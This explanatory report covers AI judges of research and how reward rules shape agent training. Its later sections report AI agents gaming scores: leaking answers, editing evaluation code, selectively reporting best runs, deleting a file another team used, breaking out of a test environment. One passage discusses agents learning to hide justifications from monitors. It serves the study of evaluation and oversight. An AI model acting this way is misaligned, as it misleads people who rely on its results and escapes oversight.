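In a test of how varied their reviews were, AI reviewers assessed 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The AI reviews of a paper resembled one another more than the human reviews did, and they often reused the same questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the human reviews each appeared for fewer than 1%. AI scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. AI scores were higher, averaging 7.3 for GPT-5.1 and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for human reviewers.

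Baumann and colleagues also studied the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, 21% of which a detection program had labelled as fully AI-generated. Among the 8,015 papers with both human and AI reviews, an accepted paper had a higher average score than a rejected one 82.2% of the time using human scores and 71.0% using AI scores. This evidence is limited because human averages probably rest on more reviews per paper, which makes them steadier. The people who made the final decisions had also read the reviews, so the scores partly caused the outcome they were used to predict.

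Baumann and colleagues also report evidence in favor of AI reviewers. When the AAAI conference provided AI reviews alongside human ones in 2026, participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. However, they thought the AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor problems and to contain technical errors. These results are consistent with having an AI list possible errors and a person decide whether they matter. Agreement between human reviewers has a kappa of only about 0.3, so it would be unfair to expect AI reviewers to be perfect. But the NeurIPS experiments measured how unreliable human reviewers are, and Baumann and colleagues ask for comparable tests of AI reviewers before a conference relies on them.

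### What running the code reveals

The 936 agents that wrote and reviewed one another's studies also served as a test of AI referees. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for less than four US cents each. According to Maier, referees who read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. If every repeated objection counts as a mistake, their balanced accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance.

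That may be too harsh, because the corrected versions disclosed the limitation, and a referee can reasonably object to a weakness that the author admits. But readers need to know whether a paper hides its weaknesses, and the journal's editor, itself an agent, concluded that these referees could not tell whether a paper did.

The editor found more problems by reading code. When the referees were unavailable, it examined three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found a mismatch between code and claim in each. One program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. One prompt contained the functions the model was supposed to discover. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. A referee with only the text would have had little chance of finding any of these. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew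 it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

Running code can also test the referees' criticisms. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms from text-only referees into scripts and ran these on the data the authors had deposited. Major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%), and minor ones did so in 24 of 120 (20%). Almost a quarter of the criticisms that overturned a conclusion had therefore been labelled "minor". The referees suggested useful checks but were poor at predicting the results.

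Code can't settle every dispute, because rerunning an analysis reproduces the result without correcting a faulty inference drawn from it. For example, of 552 abstracts that reported finding no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed.

These tests also weaken the finding, reported by Times Higher Education, that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's. The rigour scores Maier reports put the agents' papers 2.01 points ahead, but they come from the two Gemini models, which read only the text. All 21 text-only judge set-ups failed a separate, simple test that used text with scrambled words. The agents may well have been more rigorous, but ratings of this kind can't establish that.

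### The same submissions under a second judge

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested how far the results of Into the Unknown, the benchmark of open research problems, depend on its AI judge. They regraded 30 submissions with Claude Opus 5.5 in place of the official judge, GPT-6 Astra. The prompt and rubric stayed the same, but the harness and the rules for file access also changed. On the integrity gate, the verdicts were as follows:

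| | Opus 5.5 passed | Opus 5.5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra passed | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra failed | 7 | 17 |

Opus passed 12 of the 30 submissions and Astra passed six. They agreed on 22 (73%), but chance alone would produce 56% agreement, so kappa is only 0.39. Random error explains little of the disagreement, because each judge gave the same answer on at least 93% of individual conditions when it regraded a submission.

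A split as uneven as seven to one would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the pass counts alone are fairly weak evidence that Opus is more lenient. The results on individual integrity conditions are stronger evidence. On average, Opus marked 5.4 percentage points fewer of each submission's conditions as failed, a statistically significant difference. The next table shows the average share of integrity conditions that each judge marked as failed, grouped by the developer of the agents' models.

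| Models | Failed by GPT-6 Astra | Failed by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Astra and Opus ranked the three groups in the same order. Opus, an Anthropic model, put OpenAI's agents ahead of Anthropic's, so the order doesn't depend on any favouritism Astra may have towards other OpenAI models. The lead was smaller under Opus, at 6.8 percentage points compared with 13.2 under Astra. Opus was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, possibly because it favours its own developer's models, but the difference between groups is small enough to be chance.

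The official pass rate of 16% on the integrity gate also changes with a different judge. No expert has settled the 438 conditions on which the judges disagreed, so it is unknown which judge is more accurate. Each agent has only three or four submissions, too few to confirm the order of individual agents. In Zendel and colleagues' comparison, changing the judge likewise altered the size of the baseline's lead but not the order.

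Two language-model judges could agree on a ranking because they share a bias, so a check that works differently is more convincing than a third language model. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' number-tracing program, which uses no language model, also ranked the two OpenAI agents highest, though perhaps partly because of how those agents label their files.

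## How the scoring rule shapes what agents learn

A judge's errors do limited harm if its scores only describe finished papers, but they matter more when developers use the scores for training or selection. In training, developers adjust the model to do more of what scored well. In search, an agent makes many attempts at one problem and keeps the one with the best score. Developers also compare whole systems and continue with the one that scores best.

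In one task in Google's audit of agent-written papers, the scoring program accepted tables in which agents had moved values into the wrong columns. The consequences of such a flaw depend on how the score is used. An agent that searches for the highest score on this task may keep a scrambled table, which spoils one paper. A model trained on the same score may learn to scramble tables in later tasks too. If a developer uses the task to choose between two agents, the one that scrambles more tables may win, and everyone who uses it gets the worse agent.

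### Training an agent on replications

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday to replicate published figures. Their task set, Replica, has 310 tasks from 100 papers. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure removed. It has one hour on a seventh of a graphics processor to produce the figure from its own experiments. If the original experiment is too large for these limits, the agent has to design a smaller one that still tests the claim. They trained Faraday on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers and held back the other 68, which come from papers that apply AI to other sciences.

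No program can mark such work as simply right or wrong, so the reward comes from an AI judge:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for the task without seeing the original figure, so that the rubric covers the paper's claims and not details such as axis ranges. The agent never sees the rubric.
2. Faraday makes eight attempts. It is a small model, with 27 billion parameters, and it directs a much larger coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, as a tool.
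3. The judge, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, has ten minutes to examine each attempt's code, log and figure next to the original figure, and it can rerun the code. It gives a score from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria: visual match, support for the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, use of the computing budget, and scientific integrity.
4. The reward is the average of the five scores. To reduce noise, the judge assesses each attempt three times.
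5. A training method called GRPO makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

In its standard form, GRPO calculates

advantage = (attempt's reward - average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and changes the model more when the advantage is further from zero. Only differences within the group of eight count. If the attempts are about equally good, most of those differences are noise from the judge, and the model learns from chance. Falck and colleagues therefore needed a consistent judge. They also had the judge estimate how much each step contributed to the result, so that training changes the important steps most.

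### How well the judge matched experts

To validate the judge, Falck and colleagues collected 117 rankings of attempts from 20 researchers who had or were completing a PhD. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of *t* means the rankings agree on (1 + *t*)/2 of the pairs.

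| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two runs of a simpler judge without task rubrics | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and experts | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Simpler judge and experts | 0.15 | about 58% |

The rubric clearly made the judge more consistent, but it hardly improved agreement with experts. Falck and colleagues chose test tasks on which the two judges disagreed most, so agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks. Even so, the evidence that the reward reflects expert judgment is much weaker than the evidence that it is stable.

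### What improved

Before training, Faraday's underlying model was the weakest agent in the comparison, even with Codex as a tool. After training, it beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the held-out tasks. Its average score across the held-out tasks was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Rewriting GPT-5.5's prompt over 24 rounds did not help it much, so Faraday's improvement probably required training. Both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 now have successors.

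Faraday also experimented more carefully than Claude in some attempts. For example, one figure shows whether skills an agent learned by exploring a game carry over to new tasks. Faraday ran the learning phase and then tested the skills. Claude's best attempt skipped the learning phase and supplied a library that already contained the target skills, so it could not test whether learned skills carry over.

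These examples come from the tasks where the judge gave Faraday its largest leads, and the held-out scores come from the same judge that provided the reward. Part of the gain could therefore be adaptation to that judge's preferences. Experts offer some independent support, preferring Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, but Falck and colleagues had chosen cases in which the judge strongly favoured Faraday. The result shows that experts usually agree with the judge about a large lead but not, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, which agent they would prefer on a random task.

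### What the reward leaves out

Integrity is one of five equally weighted criteria, so a high score elsewhere can make up for cheating. A dishonest attempt that scores 0 for integrity and 0.9 on everything else gets a reward of 0.72. An honest attempt that scores 1 for integrity and 0.6 on everything else gets 0.68, so training would favour the dishonest one. Cheating increases the reward whenever it raises the other four scores by more than 0.25 on average. A judge that noticed the cheating would probably also mark down the experiment, which would reduce the benefit of cheating. But Faraday's advantage over Claude came from visual match, support for the claim and the depth of its experiments, while the two were about equal on integrity.

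The reward also has no criterion for clear writing or tidy code. The original authors looked at Faraday's replications of figures from four of the papers. They praised parts of the work but found some of the writing poor and some of the code needlessly convoluted.

A more serious omission is that the scoring rule doesn't account for papers that are wrong. Two of the five criteria compare the agent's result with the published one, so an agent whose honest experiment contradicts the paper is likely to lose points even if the paper is mistaken. An agent trained this way may learn to expect published claims to hold. That assumption is reasonable for the well-known papers in Replica, but bad for an agent whose job is to find out which papers replicate.

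Replica also doesn't cover the choice of a question. Falck and colleagues used Claude to generate 20 variants of existing tasks, each with a new dataset or a new claim, and the judge preferred Faraday's work to GPT-5.5's on 19 of them. They caution that they never validated the judge on generated tasks. The judge also has less to check these results against, because the tasks have no published figure.

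### Keeping the best attempt

Search doesn't change the model, but it determines which result the model builds on. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to The AI Scientist. In the new system, several agents work in parallel, and each keeps its best program so far. A new program replaces the old one only if it runs correctly and scores strictly higher. The system separately checks whether the program carried out the planned test of the hypothesis, but this check doesn't affect which program the agent keeps. A program can therefore become the basis for later work without having tested the idea behind it.

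Agents can also misread their own scores. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the logs of earlier agent runs, including 310 experiments on training a small language model faster and 150 on hardware design. In the training experiments, agents built on 91% of the results they judged to be improvements, but only 16% of those results had beaten the best so far. They built on only 20% of the results they judged not to be improvements, so a false success was very likely to influence later experiments. In hardware design, 29% of the results judged to be improvements were real improvements, but agents built on results they judged to be improvements no more often than on those they judged to be failures (52% compared with 60%).

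### The inversion problem

A score can be measured correctly and still favour the worse method if it averages over different kinds of cases. Suppose a test has 90 easy cases and 10 hard ones:

| | Easy cases (90) | Hard cases (10) | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Method B | 92% | 20% | 84.8% |

B's average is (90 × 92% + 10 × 20%) / 100 = 84.8%. Its gain of 12 points on the easy cases adds 10.8 points to the average, while its loss of 60 points on the hard cases takes away only 6. B would win even if it failed every hard case, with 82.8%. In general, if a share *h* of the cases is hard, a method that gains *g* points on the easy cases and loses *l* on the hard ones has the higher average whenever

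(1 - h) × g > h × l

Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, call this an inversion and give an example from a model that predicts how much land burns in wildfires. The model predicted too much fire in several regions that rarely burn. An agent could raise the overall score by lowering the predictions, but this risked making them too low for boreal forests, which do burn. In one run, the agent produced two candidates:

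| Candidate | Overall score | Change in the boreal score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong correction | 0.6774 | -0.086 |
| Mild correction | 0.6767 | -0.004 |

An agent that keeps the highest-scoring candidate would choose the strong correction and make the boreal predictions worse. However, the overall scores differ by only 0.0007, which is within the noise, so the average gave no real reason to prefer either candidate. The problem is milder than in the calculation above, where the worse method has a clearly better average. Srinivasan and Paragiri present the run as a single clean instance and do not estimate how often inversions occur.

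### Choosing between systems

Developers who test several versions of an agent and keep the highest-scoring one face the same selection effect as an agent that reports its best run. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) covers 5,024 runs of small coding agents. Three modified agents led their first comparisons. On new tasks, their scores differed from the unmodified agent's by -0.35, -0.39 and +4.10 points. The third difference was large compared with the variation between runs, but it was not consistent across code repositories, so the paper does not count it as an improvement.

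The same paper puts the standard deviation of a single score at about 1.56 tasks out of 58. If a developer tested six equally good agents with that much noise, the highest scorer would average about two tasks above its true level, an apparent lead of 3.4 percentage points. A developer who repeats this with every new version can report steady progress even if the agents aren't improving.

### Reward hacking in research tasks

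Agents have also raised their scores by cheating. When an early version of The AI Scientist ran experiments that took too long, it tried to extend the time limit instead of making the code faster. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite tests in which agents altered the evaluation code or used held-out data when they had the chance.

Selective reporting is harder to classify. Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise InnovationEval, an October 2026 study by Owen of Epoch AI. Agents carried out many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this briefly or not at all. Their logs show that they were aware they were doing this. When Owen removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained. Every number came from a real run, so a check for invented results would have found nothing wrong.

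Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the most recent comparison of models, covers ordinary tasks rather than research. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using. The table shows eight of the 20 models. The rates for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

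| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Because there are only 25 scenarios, the small gap between Astra and Sol means little, but the larger gaps are too wide to dismiss. A claim about how often "AI agents" cheat is therefore not very useful unless it names the model.

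A cheating rate measured on single runs can greatly understate the risk in a system that selects the best of many. Suppose an agent cheats in 0.8% of its attempts, independently each time, and cheating always earns the top score. A search that keeps the best of 100 attempts will then return a cheat 55% of the time (1 - 0.992^100). At a rate of 4.1%, it will do so 98% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent and cheating is probably common on some tasks and absent on others.

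It is unclear whether the rates carry over to research. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, which suggests that research could lead to more cheating. But Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their agents' six-day projects. Cheating during training may also have wider effects. InternetUA describes an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

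### Hidden final tests

A developer can let the agent search on one set of data and score its final result on another. Lange and colleagues' system checks before a project starts that the two sets do not overlap. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, coding agents tuned their work on one year's data, and tests on a later year's data showed how much the first scores had overstated each gain. Tests on new tasks also did not confirm any of the early leads of the three modified coding agents.

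Hidden tests are less useful for detecting whether an agent cheated. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for example by editing the test files. An AI judge recognised clear cases very well, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

Hiding the answers also gives agents a reason to look for them. InternetUA reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Isolated runs, like those at ARIA, give agents less opportunity to search for answers. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, closing loopholes in the environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before.

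A hidden test also becomes less reliable each time developers use it to choose between systems, because each choice slightly favors systems that got lucky on that test. *Contain, Conform, Compare* reports that its pool of validated tasks is almost used up.

### Separate scores for separate cases

In the calculation above, giving the easy and hard groups equal weight would leave A at 80% and reduce B to 56%. Reporting a separate score for each group would be better still, because any average can hide a failure in one of them.

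Srinivasan and Paragiri had already instructed their agent to check each region, but a version with only those instructions still made the boreal predictions worse. They therefore moved the decision to a separate program. It waits for the agent to finish a candidate, has another model examine the regional results, and can reject the candidate or make the agent continue. In the run with the two corrections, the program rejected the higher-scoring one. This single run shows that the method can work, but not how often it changes a decision.

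A rule against harming any group may reward overly cautious changes. The mild correction barely changed the boreal score, and another run under the same program ended by keeping the original model. Noise makes this worse because a test covering ten groups, each with an independent 5% chance of showing harm by accident, will reject a harmless method about 40% of the time (1 - 0.95^10). Agents can also tailor a method to the groups used for scoring. To prevent this, Srinivasan and Paragiri hid the regional groupings and banned rules that single out particular places.

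### Credit for sound negative results

If only improvements earn a reward, an agent with a failed idea has a reason to keep trying analyses until one looks good. In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) removed that incentive in a population of about 10,000 research agents. Groups of agents compete for computing time by submitting proposals. Reviewers award the time before anyone knows the results, so a group doesn't lose any of it for a negative result.

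Asaria and colleagues' agents reported their failures. One group of agents found that widening a model late in training made it unusable, and another found that its two remedies for a demographic bias did not work. In a separate test, Asaria and colleagues asked a group for a combinatorics proof simple enough to check by hand. The group did not find one, and reported how far each technique had got instead of inventing a proof. These results are encouraging, but Asaria and colleagues did not compare these agents with others rewarded for positive results, and outside experts have not yet reviewed the papers.

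Funding proposals encourages agents to write more of them, and one small call for proposals attracted nearly a hundred. Giving credit for negative results can reward agents for giving up early, which agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did even without that incentive. Small experiments often miss real effects, so an agent could also collect credit for negative results by running many small experiments. A better rule would give credit only if the agent had shown beforehand that its experiment was large enough to detect a real effect.

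### Required logs

Logs exposed the selective reporting in InnovationEval. In the study by Luo and colleagues, they substantially improved an AI judge's ability to spot hidden failures. Logs can also contain the agent's reasons. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72% of the episodes with cheating included an explicit justification, often one that treated the shortcut as a legitimate solution. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has an AI monitor read the full record of each cybersecurity test, and treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

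A rule that only requires logs rewards an agent for producing a lot of them, which makes a wrong number more likely to match a logged value by accident. A better rule would require a link from each reported number to the run that produced it, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend. Using the monitor's verdict in the training reward is also risky. The agent might stop cheating, but it might instead learn to leave the justification out of the log, and the monitor's scores would improve in both cases.

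### Integrity as a condition

Instead of averaging integrity with other qualities, a developer can make it a condition:

reward = I × average of the other criteria

where I is 1 if the work passes the integrity check and 0 if it fails. In the earlier example, the dishonest attempt would fall from 0.72 to 0, and the honest one would get 0.6. *Identical Runs, Different Results* provides some evidence for this order of steps. A few attempts were enough to select a good piece of work, provided that the developers first excluded those that broke the rules.

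The condition gives an agent a strong reason to be accurate in whatever the judge examines, which may be only part of the paper. On Into the Unknown, Claude Opus 5.5 met over 90% of the integrity conditions, but the number-tracing program could certify only 14% of its numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that a judge who checks a few headline numbers can overrate such an agent. However, the program fails to certify many sound numbers, and only 1% of Opus's numbers were missing from its result files, so the gap may come mostly from labelling. If the judge checked numbers drawn at random from the whole paper, an agent could not learn which ones to get right.

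A strict condition can also leave an agent with nothing to learn from. GRPO needs differences in reward within each group of attempts at a task. Only 21 of the 135 submissions to Into the Unknown passed the integrity check. If an agent passed at that rate and made eight independent attempts at a task, all eight would fail 26% of the time, and the agent would learn nothing from them because every reward would be zero. Six of the nine agents never passed, so they would have learned nothing. A developer could begin with partial credit for integrity and introduce the strict condition once the agent passes often enough, but by then the agent may have learned that some cheating is rewarded.
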